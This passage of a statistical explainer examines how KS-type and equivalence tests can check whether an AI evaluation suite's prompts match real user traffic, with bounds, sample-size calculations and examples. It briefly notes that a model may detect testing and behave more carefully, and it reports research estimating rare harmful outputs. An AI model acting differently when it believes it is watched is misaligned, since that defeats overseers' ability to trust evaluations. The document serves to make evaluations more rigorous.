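The KS test is better for shifts, and Kuiper's test is better for the other two. *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (2022) makes the same recommendation, based on simulations of versions that add noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Those versions might suit a company reluctant to release exact figures about its users. *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (2018) also advises against the KS test for differences in scale.

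In *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests…*, Linden (2026) simulated three groups, one of which differed from the other two. When the difference was only in the centre of the distribution, the KS test had the most power. When it was in the tail, the Anderson–Darling test rejected in 61.8% of runs with 4,000 observations, while the KS and Cramér–von Mises tests rejected in close to 5%, their false-alarm rate. When the difference was diffuse, the Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises tests both had more power than the KS test once there were at least 2,000 observations. Although the observations had unequal weights and power was lower than with two groups, the tests ranked in the same order as in an earlier two-group study.

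In *Comparing Distributions*, Engmann and Cousineau found that the Anderson–Darling test outperformed the KS test even for shifts. With samples of 16 to 64 drawn from distributions resembling human response times, its power was up to 36 percentage points higher for shifts and up to about five points higher for differences in spread. Part of this advantage comes from the small samples, in which the KS test's real false-alarm rate was below the nominal 5%. The type of difference also matters. A shift moves the whole curve, which favors the Anderson–Darling test because it averages differences along the curve's entire length, whereas Linden's central difference was concentrated where the KS test is strongest.

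The KS test does rather poorly when its power is averaged over many kinds of difference. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) found that its mean power in one-sample comparisons with continuous data was 50%, compared with 53% for Cramér–von Mises, 57% for Kuiper and 59% for Anderson–Darling. Such averages depend on which cases the simulation includes. An auditor mainly worried about unusually long prompts has good reason to choose Anderson–Darling, provided they choose it before seeing the results.

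### Kinds of prompt that the evaluation lacks

No choice of feature or test statistic helps much with kinds of prompt that are rare. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of traffic is of a kind that the evaluation lacks, and that the evaluation matches the rest of the traffic perfectly. Let $Q$ be the distribution of evaluation prompts and $R$ the distribution of the missing kind. Then traffic has the distribution

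$$P=(1-\varepsilon)Q+\varepsilon R,$$

and for any event $A$,

$$P(A)-Q(A)=\varepsilon\,\big(R(A)-Q(A)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the probabilities of any event in the two populations differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a feature $f$, the KS distance is the largest such difference over events of the form "$f$ is at or below $x$", so it is also at most $\varepsilon$, whether $f$ is length, a toxicity score or a coordinate of an embedding. A perfect detector, with a value of 1 for the missing kind and 0 for everything else, has a KS distance of exactly $\varepsilon$.

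In the running example, the evaluation prompts could entirely omit a kind of request that makes up 6% of traffic, and no feature's KS distance would reach the threshold. If the model fails on every such request and on nothing else, its failure rate is zero in the evaluation and 6% in deployment.

For a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the threshold has to fall to 0.001. With samples of equal size, this means

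$$1.358\sqrt{2/n}=0.001,$$

or about 3.7 million prompts in each sample. Even with unlimited traffic data, the auditor would need 1.84 million evaluation prompts. The Anderson–Darling test would do better if the missing prompts were the longest in the traffic, but the gap would still reach its critical value only with around 390,000 evaluation prompts.

Someone who knows which kind of prompt to look for needs far fewer prompts. If that kind made up 0.1% of the evaluation population too, a sample of 3,000 evaluation prompts would contain none of it only 5% of the time. Finding none in 3,000 is therefore evidence of a mismatch, and it takes about one six-hundredth of the data needed with the KS threshold. That threshold is set to allow for chance gaps near the median, which a yes-or-no feature this rare never produces. A permutation test on the output of a detector for these prompts would avoid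 the unnecessarily high threshold, but building the detector requires having thought of that kind of prompt. With only 500 evaluation prompts, even a perfect detector wouldn't help, because 61% of samples that size would contain none of these prompts even if the populations matched.

### Counting rare cases and oversampling them

An evaluator who suspects that a rare kind of prompt causes failures can measure the failures directly instead of testing for a match. The simplest method is to run the model on a random sample of traffic and count the failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that $N$ independent samples contain on average only $Np$ cases of an event with probability $p$. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, a direct count found 8 failures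 in 100,000 runs of a model on one task. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, so even with that many runs, the upper bound is more than four times the lower bound.

Stratified sampling divides traffic into kinds, tests each kind separately and combines the results. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of traffic and the model fails on a share $\theta_k$ of that kind, the overall failure rate is $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same sum to account for automated graders that are more reliable on some responses than on others.

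Suppose 0.1% of user prompts are about a certain medicine and the model fails on half of them, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample of 10,000 user prompts would contain about ten prompts about the medicine, and the model would fail on about five of those. With stratified sampling, the auditor would run a lightweight classifier over all 100,000 user prompts, find about 100 on the medicine, and run the model on those. This estimates the medicine's contribution as precisely as running the model on all 100,000 prompts would, with a thousandth of the model runs.

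Stratification reduces the number of tests needed only for the kinds of prompt that the auditor singled out. If the auditor also tests 500 of the remaining prompts and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 0.6%, which is 12 times the contribution from the medicine. The remaining prompts also include any about the medicine that the classifier overlooked, and a sample of 500 would probably miss them. An auditor can therefore use stratification to measure a suspected problem with fewer tests, but can't use it to establish a low overall failure rate without knowing that failures are rare among the remaining prompts.

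In importance sampling, the evaluator draws cases from a distribution that makes failures common, then multiplies each result by the ratio of the case's real probability to its probability under that distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to benchmark questions, using a search to find inputs prone to failure and sample them more often. Models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The method needs the real probability of every input, which is easy to calculate for a benchmark that draws its questions uniformly but unknown for deployment traffic.

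In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a different rare event, a harmful response to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the responses by how likely the original model was to produce them. The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the automated judge that decides which responses are harmful.

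Rare harmful responses make prompts harder to compare. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they took its single most predictable response, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was $5\times10^{-12}$ for an eleven-word question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 0.0015 for a ten-word paraphrase. A test on prompt length would barely distinguish the two prompts.

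Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and say that extending the study to realistic user prompts would be valuable future work. Eshra and colleagues estimate probabilities over an artificial distribution of token sequences, which they construct from another model's embeddings. They warn that their results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The most efficient methods therefore take less work than direct counting partly because they replace deployment traffic with something easier to sample, so the auditor still has to check how the two compare.

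### Trivial differences in large samples

With large samples on both sides, the test has the opposite problem and detects very small differences. If the auditor has 100,000 evaluation prompts and 100,000 user prompts, the threshold falls to 0.006. By Massey's bound, the test then has at least a 96% chance of detecting a shift with a KS distance of just 0.01.

For prompt lengths whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, a KS distance of 0.006 corresponds to prompts that are 1.5% longer, or a little over half a word if the median prompt has 40 words. Counting hyphenated words differently in the two samples could produce such a gap, and two successive months of the same product's traffic probably differ by more. At this sample size, a set of evaluation prompts is unlikely to pass the test unless it was taken from the traffic itself.

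A gap of 0.006 can also be serious, because it could mean that the evaluation lacks a kind of prompt that makes up 0.6% of traffic. If the model fails on all of those prompts, the failure rate is 0.6 percentage points higher in deployment than in the evaluation, a large increase for a developer who expects one failure in 10,000. The p-value is the same whether the gap comes from counting hyphens or from a missing kind of prompt. To find out which, the auditor has to find the lengths at which the curves diverge and read some prompts of those lengths.

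Whoever chooses the sample size can largely determine the test's result. If the true KS distance is 0.03, the test will almost certainly reject with 100,000 prompts on each side, but it usually won't with 500, where the threshold is 0.086. A developer who wants to report a match could therefore test fewer prompts.

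## What a non-rejection establishes about one feature

A non-rejection may mean that two populations are alike, or that the samples were too small to reveal how they differ. Developers comparing prompts can therefore get the result they want from a small sample. The same problem arises in replication research. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) discusses large projects that repeated published experiments and counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect. Almost any replication can succeed in this sense if the samples are small enough.

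Researchers often overlook the second possibility. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined the discussion sections of 599 articles published between 2009 and 2021. It estimates that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding took it to show that there was no effect.

### Why a p-value of 0.6 is not a 60% chance of a match

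Suppose the auditor compares 500 evaluation lengths with 100,000 traffic lengths and gets a $D$ of 0.034 and a p-value of 0.6. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that reading first among 25 common misinterpretations.

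That probability depends on how common matching suites are and on the power of the test. For example, an auditor might test 100 evaluation suites of 500 prompts each, where ten match the traffic's lengths exactly and the other 90 have prompts that are about 10% too short. Nine or ten of the matching suites pass. The test's power against the other 90 is between 17% and 61%, so between 35 and 75 of those also pass. Only 11% to 21% of the suites that pass are matches. If 90 of the 100 suites matched instead, the figure would be 91% to 96%. The auditor can't tell from the p-value which situation is closer to the truth.

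Bayesian methods make this dependence explicit. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other. If an auditor thought a match three times as likely as a mismatch, and the Bayes factor favored a match by two to one, the odds would become six to one in favor of a match.

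People who write tests and people who use a chat product will not produce exactly the same distribution of prompt lengths, so it is hardly worth assigning a probability to an exact match. The auditor needs to know how large the difference could be.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the populations differ by an amount that matters. Let $\Delta$ be the KS distance between the two populations and $\theta$ the equivalence margin. The hypotheses are

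$$H_0:\ \Delta\ge\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ \Delta<\theta.$$

Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that the populations are close. The significance level now caps the probability of declaring a match when the difference is at least $\theta$. This also changes the developer's incentives, because a test with too few prompts will usually fail to establish a match.

Halsey traces the idea to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who proposed in 1954 to test whether two means differ by less than the smallest amount that would matter. Drug regulators now rely on such tests. They treat two versions of a drug as bioequivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average effects on a measure such as blood concentration lies between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

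Tomek and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with heart rates, treating a difference of up to three beats per minute as negligible. In the first comparison, between two small groups, the difference is non-significant (p = 0.28), but the data do not rule out a difference of more than three beats, so the result is inconclusive. In the second, with many more measurements, the difference is again non-significant, but the data rule out a difference of more than three beats. In the third, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

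A KS distance can't be negative, so the auditor needs only one one-sided test, rather than the two needed to compare means, where a mean can be too high or too low. The auditor calculates a 95% upper confidence bound for $\Delta$ and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the bound is below $\theta$.

Equivalence tests also exist for features without a natural order, such as topic. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) develops one that can compare two populations by the largest difference in any category's share. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the approach to data with many dimensions.

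Another way to tolerate small differences is to widen the ordinary null hypothesis. In *On approximate validation of models*, del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019) test whether a distribution could be a mixture of a given model and a small share $\varepsilon$ of something else. They also estimate the smallest $\varepsilon$ that would explain the data. Traffic that contains a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation has this mixture structure. But closeness is still the null hypothesis, so a small enough sample would still pass. Liu and Gandy point out that tests of this type can't establish that a difference is absent.

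### An upper bound on the KS distance

To bound $\Delta$, the auditor has to allow for the error in each sample's curve. Let $F$ and $G$ be the population curves for evaluation prompts and traffic. At any length,

$$F-G=(F-F_n)+(F_n-G_m)+(G_m-G).$$

The middle term is at most $D$ in absolute value, so $\Delta$ is at most $D$ plus the largest error in each sample's curve. Underwood and Paillusson use the same inequality.

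Massart's bound from 1990 limits those errors. It supplies the best possible constant for the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_x|F_n(x)-F(x)|>\epsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The auditor wants the whole bound to fail with probability at most $\alpha$, and so allows each sample a probability of $\alpha/2$. Setting $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}=\alpha/2$ gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(4/\alpha)/2n}$. Doing the same for the traffic sample gives, with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$,

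$$\Delta\le D+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

For a 95% bound, $\ln(4/\alpha)$ is 4.38, and the allowance is 0.066 for the 500 evaluation prompts and 0.005 for the 100,000 user prompts. If the observed $D$ is 0.04, the ordinary test does not reject, since the threshold is 0.061 and the p-value is 0.40. But adding both allowances to $D$ gives an upper bound of 0.11. The share of prompts at or below some length could therefore differ between the two populations by as much as 11 percentage points, nearly three times the observed gap.

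The bound can be uninformative even when the p-value is high. In the earlier example with five prompts on each side, $D$ was 0.4 and the p-value was 0.87. Each sample's allowance is 0.66, so the bound is 0.4 + 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.72, which rules nothing out because a KS distance can't exceed 1. With 100,000 prompts on each side and a $D$ of 0.01, the p-value is about 0.0001 but the bound is 0.019. An auditor with a margin of 0.05 would conclude that the lengths differ, but by little enough to ignore.

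The auditor can't reach that margin with 500 evaluation prompts, because the allowances alone add up to 0.071. If a larger suite gave a $D$ of 0.02, the allowances would have to total at most 0.03, which would take about 3,400 evaluation prompts.

Repeated lengths do not affect the bound, since the DKW inequality holds for any distribution, but dependence between prompts does. An auditor who enters 500 as the sample size for a suite built from 25 templates will get a bound that is much too low and may declare a match without good evidence. Using one prompt from each template makes the bound valid, but the bound will be at least 0.30 even if $D$ is zero.

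### Tighter bounds

The calculation above is cautious because it assumes that both curves are as far off as the inequality allows, at the same length and in the least favorable directions. The sharper two-sample inequality that Wei and Dudley studied doesn't help directly because it assumes identical populations. Underwood and Paillusson avoid that assumption and account for the two errors being unlikely to be large together, which lowers the bound in the running example from 0.111 to 0.103. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) also improves the one-sample inequality slightly, but with 500 prompts this changes the bound by less than 0.0001.

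A larger improvement comes from looking at a single length, as in Massey's lower bound on power. Let $x^*$ be the length at which the populations are furthest apart. The auditor doesn't know $x^*$, but it is a property of the populations and doesn't depend on the samples. $D$ is at least as large as the sample gap at $x^*$. So if $\Delta$ exceeds $D$ by some amount $t$, the sample gap at $x^*$ must fall short of the true gap by at least $t$. That gap is a difference between two proportions, and an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than $e^{-2t^2/(1/n+1/m)}$. Therefore, with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$,

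$$\Delta\le D+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}.$$

In the running example, this bound is 0.095. For samples this large, the auditor can treat the difference between the proportions as normally distributed. Its standard deviation is at most 0.0224, so 1.645 standard deviations is at most 0.037, and the bound falls to 0.077. Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez (2019), in *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals*, derive the large-sample distribution of $D$ when the populations differ, without assuming continuous data. If the gap between the populations is widest at only one length, that distribution is normal, with the same standard deviation as the sample gap at that length.

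| Method | 95% upper bound (500 prompts, $D=0.04$) | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.05 if $D=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| DKW inequality for each sample | 0.111 | 3,400 |
| Underwood and Paillusson | 0.103 | 2,400 |
| Hoeffding's inequality at one length | 0.095 | 1,700 |
| Normal approximation at one length | 0.077 | 760 |

The last column is optimistic for the smaller suites because $D$ is rarely as low as 0.02 in samples of that size. With 760 evaluation prompts, it would be that low only about 8% of the time, even if the populations were identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the populations are identical, the auditor needs about 1,500 prompts with the normal approximation and 3,200 with the original DKW bound. If the populations differ a little, the auditor needs more.

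The newer inequalities therefore roughly halve the required sample size, but a suite of 500 prompts is still too small. Even with the normal approximation, it would pass only if $D$ were 0.013 or less, which would happen less than once in 100,000 attempts if the two populations were identical.

### From the KS distance to failure rates

A bound on the KS distance between length distributions is useful to an evaluator only if it also limits the error in a forecast of failures. It does so under the strong assumption that the probability of failure depends only on the prompt's length, and in the same way in both populations.

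Let $h(x)$ now be the failure rate among prompts of length $x$, and imagine its curve as a staircase. Suppose the failure rate goes up by one percentage point at 200 words. That step adds one percentage point multiplied by the share of prompts of at least 200 words to the overall failure rate. The share differs between the two populations by at most $\Delta$, so the step's contribution differs by at most $\Delta$ percentage points. The same applies to every step up or down. Adding them together gives

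$$|r_P-r_Q|=\left|\int (F-G)\,dh\right|\le \Delta\,V(h),$$

where $V(h)$ is the total rise and fall of the curve. Mathematicians know a version of this result as Koksma's inequality, which they use to bound errors in numerical integration.

If the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1% for the shortest prompts to 2% for the longest, $V(h)$ is 1.9 percentage points. With the DKW bound of 0.11, the deployment and evaluation failure rates differ by at most 0.21 percentage points. The normal approximation reduces this maximum to 0.15 percentage points. If the failure rate instead rises to 2% and then falls back to 0.1%, $V(h)$ doubles, and so does the maximum difference. The real difference is usually smaller, because it reaches the maximum only if the whole rise happens at the length where the two populations' CDFs are furthest apart.

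This limit covers the mismatch in lengths but not the sampling error in the evaluation's failure rate. If the model fails on three of the 500 evaluation prompts, the observed rate is 0.6%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%. The true rate among evaluation prompts could be 1.1 percentage points above the observed rate, five times the allowance for lengths. In this example, if the assumption about failures holds, the auditor would learn more about the deployment failure rate from a larger evaluation than from a more precise comparison of lengths.

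The auditor also has to know the shape of the failure-rate curve, and three failures provide very little information about it. The ends of the curve matter most, although few prompts are that short or that long. If the failure rate rises to 2% at 5,000 words and then to 30% for the longest documents, $V(h)$ is 29.9 percentage points and the limit on the error becomes 3.3 points. Treating the tail separately gives a tighter limit. If no more than 1% of prompts in either population are longer than 5,000 words, the gap between the curves beyond that length is at most 0.01, and the steep part adds at most 0.28 points to the original limit of 0.21. Reeve's paper includes versions of the DKW inequality that are tighter in the tails and could help bound the share of prompts over 5,000 words in each population.

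### When failures depend on more than length

The assumption is rarely plausible for prompt length, because whether a model does something harmful depends mostly on what the user asks for. Angell and colleagues found with Phi-4 that even two paraphrases of almost the same length can carry very different risks.

Strictly, the assumption can be a little weaker. Individual prompts of the same length can have different risks as long as the average failure rate at each length is the same in both populations. Let $h_Q(x)$ and $h_P(x)$ be those averages for evaluation prompts and traffic. Then

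$$r_P-r_Q=\int (F-G)\,dh_Q+\int (h_P-h_Q)\,dG.$$

The KS bound limits only the first term, which is the effect of different lengths. The second term is the average difference in failure rates between evaluation and deployment prompts of the same length. Suppose 5% of user prompts at every length ask about drug doses, the model fails on 40% of these and on no other prompts, and the evaluation includes none of them. Even if the length distributions matched exactly, with a KS distance of zero, the failure rate would be zero in the evaluation and 2% in deployment.

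The second term can also be negative. Nearly every short prompt in an adversarial benchmark is a harmful request, but most short prompts from users are harmless. An auditor who matched the lengths and then used the benchmark's failure rate to estimate the rate in deployment would probably get an estimate that is too high.

Even identical prompts can have different failure rates in evaluation and deployment if the evaluation omits the product's system prompt, tools or earlier conversation turns. The rates can also differ if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves more carefully.

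Checking the assumption that $h_P$ and $h_Q$ agree takes almost as much work as estimating the deployment failure rate directly. The auditor has to run the model on user prompts of various lengths and grade the responses. If the auditor draws those prompts at random, the results also estimate the deployment failure rate without a matching test. An easier check is to group the evaluation prompts by topic and compare failure rates across topics for prompts of similar length. If the rates differ a lot, the overall rate depends on the mix of topics, and the auditor also has to compare that mix between evaluation and deployment.

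A feature that predicts failure better than length makes the assumption more believable. The ideal feature would be a score that gives the probability that the model fails on a prompt and is equally accurate for both populations. But the failure-rate curve for such a score is steep. If the scores run from 0 to 1, $V(h)$ is 100 percentage points, and a KS bound of 0.11 allows an error of up to 11 points. The auditor would do better to compare the score's average in the two samples, which estimates the difference in failure rates directly. A bound on the KS distance therefore limits the error most tightly for features that have little to do with failure, but the assumption is also least believable for those features.

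### Setting the margin

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying the margin before seeing the data, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. Tomek and colleagues add that there is no universal rule for choosing it and that researchers should justify their choice. For an evaluator, the natural starting point is the largest acceptable error in the forecast failure rate. Dividing that error by the total rise and fall of the failure-rate curve gives

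$$\theta=\frac{\text{tolerable error}}{V(h)}.$$

If the auditor can accept an error of 0.1 percentage points and $V(h)$ is 1.9 points, the margin is 0.053. This is close to the 0.05 used above, so about 1,500 evaluation prompts might be enough. But a developer concerned about one additional failure in 10,000 prompts can accept an error of only 0.01 points. The margin then falls to 0.0053, and about 260,000 prompts in each sample would be needed for an 80% chance of passing, even if the populations were identical.

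Since $V(h)$ is uncertain, the auditor should use a pessimistic value. A developer could estimate the curve from an earlier model's responses to real traffic, although the new model may fail on different prompts.

Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin to the smallest value at which the test has a chosen power, such as 80%, for the available sample. For the auditor with 500 prompts, this approach, with the normal approximation, gives a margin of about 0.085. This helps in judging whether a comparison is worth running, but it doesn't make a difference of 0.085 acceptable. A smaller suite would get a larger margin, and so a more lenient standard.

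Someone who sets the margin after seeing the result can choose one just large enough to pass. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the upper bound along with $D$ and the sample sizes. If the reported bound is 0.11, readers who need a margin of 0.05 can see that the comparison does not meet it, which they could not tell from a p-value of 0.40 alone.

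## Testing many features at once

An auditor who compares only prompt lengths learns nothing about topics, tone or what users reveal about themselves. The usual extension is to compute many features and run a separate KS test on each. DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, does this and then combines the p-values. The features can be hand-picked, such as length and toxicity, or they can be the coordinates of an embedding.

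### One test per feature

Suppose the auditor uses an embedding model that produces 768 numbers for each prompt. Testing each number separately at a significance level of 0.05 would give about 38 false alarms on average even if the populations were identical. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with $K$ tests the auditor rejects if any p-value is below $\alpha/K$, here 0.05/768 or about 0.000065. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most $K\times\alpha/K=\alpha$, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

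That argument holds however strongly the features depend on one another. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of how to detect changes in machine-learning systems' input data, uses the correction for this reason.

The price is a higher threshold for each feature. Using the first term of the large-sample formula, the auditor rejects if any feature has

$$D>\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}.$$

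Adding irrelevant features makes a real mismatch easier to miss. In the running example, the threshold rises from 0.061 for one feature to 0.102 for 768. A test on one coordinate has at least an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations when run alone, but between a 16% and a 68% chance as one of 768 tests. The auditor would need about 1,400 evaluation prompts to bring the threshold back to 0.061.

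The correction can also be stricter than necessary, because embedding coordinates are often correlated. If all 768 features were identical, the false-alarm rate would be 0.0065% instead of 5%. A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor shuffles whole prompts between the two groups, records the largest $D$ among all 768 features, and repeats this many times to see how large that maximum gets by chance. Because each prompt's 768 numbers stay together, the shuffled data preserve the correlations.

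DataEval also offers a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected proportion of rejections that are false. The most common version rejects at least one feature if, for some $k$, at least $k$ of the p-values are no greater than $k\alpha/K$. For example, 77 p-values of 0.005 or less would be enough, even if none came close to 0.000065. A $D$ of about 0.078 in a tenth of the coordinates would therefore be enough, so this correction is better at finding small differences that affect many features.

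An auditor who wants to show that every feature's KS distance is small does not need to correct for the number of features. The feature that differs most between the populations can't have a sample $D$ above the largest one observed. Adding the single-feature allowance of 0.037 to that largest $D$ therefore gives an approximate 95% upper bound for all 768 features. But the largest of 768 values is usually high. If the features were independent and the populations identical, it would typically be about 0.088, giving a bound of 0.125. For an 80% chance of meeting a margin of 0.05, the auditor would need about 3,500 evaluation prompts, compared with 1,500 for a single feature.

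### Matching features and mismatched combinations

These tests compare the distribution of each feature on its own (the marginal distributions) and ignore how the features occur together (the joint distribution). *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2021) gives this as the reason one-dimensional KS tests are poor at distinguishing between distributions with many features.

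Suppose two features each have a standard normal distribution in both populations, but are uncorrelated among evaluation prompts and have a correlation of 0.9 in traffic. Each feature's KS distance is zero, so the tests would reject only at their false-alarm rate, no matter how many prompts the auditor collected. But the difference between the two features has a variance of 2 in the evaluation and $2-2\times0.9=0.2$ in traffic. The KS distance for this difference is 0.25, about four times the single-feature threshold. The two features are within 0.72 of each other in 89% of traffic prompts and only 39% of evaluation prompts.

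The same thing can happen with a risky topic and a claimed professional role. Suppose that in both populations, 10% of prompts ask about drug doses and 10% come from people who say they are nurses. The evaluation's writers varied one thing at a time, so none of their prompts combines the two. Among real users, nurses ask about doses much more often than other people.

| Kind of prompt | Evaluation | Traffic |
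|---|---|---|
| Nurse asking about doses | 0% | 8% |
| Someone else asking about doses | 10% | 2% |
| Nurse asking about something else | 10% | 2% |
| Neither | 80% | 88% |

Two features can each have the same distribution in the evaluation and in deployment even if their combination doesn't. Suppose one feature records whether the user is a nurse and the other records whether the prompt asks about doses. Both match exactly, but nurses asking about doses send 8% of deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. If the model gives a dangerous answer to half of these nurses and to nobody else, its failure rate is zero in the evaluation and 4% in deployment. A feature that recorded the combination would have a KS distance of 0.08, but the auditor would have to think of testing it.

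Comparing every pair of features would expose this mismatch but could miss others. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, construct an example from groups of three yes-or-no features. In each group, the first two features are independent coin flips, and the third is "yes" exactly when the first two agree. Any two of the three behave like independent coin flips, yet only four of the eight possible combinations occur. Suppose an evaluation had this pattern, while all eight combinations were equally common in traffic. A model that failed only on one of the missing combinations would never fail in the evaluation but would fail 12.5% of the time in deployment.

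### How many projections are enough

The difference between two features is a projection, a weighted sum that reduces all of a prompt's features to one number. Testing the coordinates of an embedding means testing 768 projections, and the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary, because rotating all the embeddings together would change the features but preserve every distance between prompts. In the example with two normal features, a 45-degree rotation would replace them with their rescaled sum and difference. The KS distances would then be 0.08 and 0.25 instead of zero, so separate tests could find the mismatch. The auditor could find this rotation by applying principal component analysis, a standard method for choosing uncorrelated axes, to the traffic.

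Testing every one-dimensional projection would be enough in principle, because Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions that agree on all of them are the same. A fixed, finite set isn't enough. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, point out that for any such set there is a normal distribution and a non-normal one that agree on every projection in it. This is possible because each projection determines a distribution's characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform, only along a single line, so the function can still vary away from the chosen lines.

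A finite set of lines can be enough if the auditor knows the general shape of both distributions. Fraiman and colleagues prove that $(d^2+d)/2$ suitably chosen lines are enough for elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution, where $d$ is the number of features. A covariance matrix has $(d^2+d)/2$ separate entries, and each projection provides one equation for them. With fewer lines, some other elliptical distribution always gives the same results. Two features require three lines, so testing each feature separately is not enough. With 768 features, the number is 295,296, and one set that works consists of every feature and every sum of two different features.

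Testing many combinations of features can still be useful, because the Bonferroni threshold grows slowly with the number of tests. If the auditor tests every feature, plus the sum and the difference of every pair, there are 589,824 tests and the threshold is 0.131. The pair of features with a correlation of 0.9 in traffic would almost certainly cause a rejection with only 500 evaluation prompts. But embeddings may not be elliptically distributed, and these tests would completely miss Zhu and Shao's three-feature pattern.

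The auditor can also choose the projections at random. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025) describes the theory. If extreme values are rare enough, two different distributions differ when projected onto almost every line, so a single random projection will almost surely distinguish them given unlimited data. With limited data, the difference may be far too small to detect. Suppose the auditor's 768 features are independent and standard normal, except for one pair with a correlation of 0.9 in traffic. A random projection gives each of those two features very little weight, and its KS distance is typically around 0.0002.

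*Refereeing the Referees* (2024) compares tests for validating simulated scientific data. One is a "sliced" KS test, which combines the results from many projections. Another averages the KS statistics of the original features and, according to the paper, is not expected to be directly sensitive to correlations. The sliced test can detect correlations in principle, but combining many random projections would help little when nearly all of them have a KS distance close to zero.

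### Evaluation sets built to match

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is "trivial to construct" a change in the data that leaves the tested features unchanged. They speculate that such changes may be extremely unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the test, but they rely on experiments instead of a proof. In their image experiments, separate KS tests performed about as well as one test of all the features together.

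Rabanser and colleagues' argument is plausible for changes that arise naturally. When a product gains a new group of users, there is no obvious reason for every feature's distribution to stay the same while only the combinations change. But with a small suite, the distributions only have to match approximately to pass. In the nurse example, the share of prompts about doses could be 10% in the evaluation and 15% in traffic. The KS distance would be 0.05, half the Bonferroni threshold for 768 features.

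The argument is much weaker for evaluation prompts, because developers may deliberately make them resemble traffic. A developer who isn't trying to evade a test could still create the counterexample by measuring the distributions of topic, claimed profession and length in traffic, drawing a value from each one separately, and asking a language model to write a prompt with those three properties. If the model follows the instructions, all three features match traffic apart from sampling error. But drawing the values separately removes every connection between the features, so prompts from claimed nurses are no more likely to be about doses than any other prompts.

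Selecting prompts can have a similar effect. Suppose a red team has written 5,000 attacks, and the developer picks 500 whose lengths match those of traffic. The suite passes the length test even though every prompt in it is an attack. Its $D$ may even be suspiciously low. For a random sample of 500 prompts from traffic, $D$ would average about 0.039 and fall below 0.015 only about once in 8,000 samples. An auditor who sees a value below 0.015 should ask how the developer chose the prompts.

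If nobody used the tested features to build the suite, a match on twenty of them is some evidence that the suite would also match on a twenty-first. That evidence largely disappears if the developer adjusted the suite until those twenty features matched. The auditor can address this by choosing new features after the developer has finalized the suite. Testing the same features on a fresh sample of traffic does not help, because a suite with the right distribution of lengths will match the lengths in any sample from the same month. Matching on length can still be worthwhile because it removes the part of the error in the failure rate that comes from length, but passing a length test afterwards is almost no evidence that the prompts match in other ways.

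### KS distances for several features together

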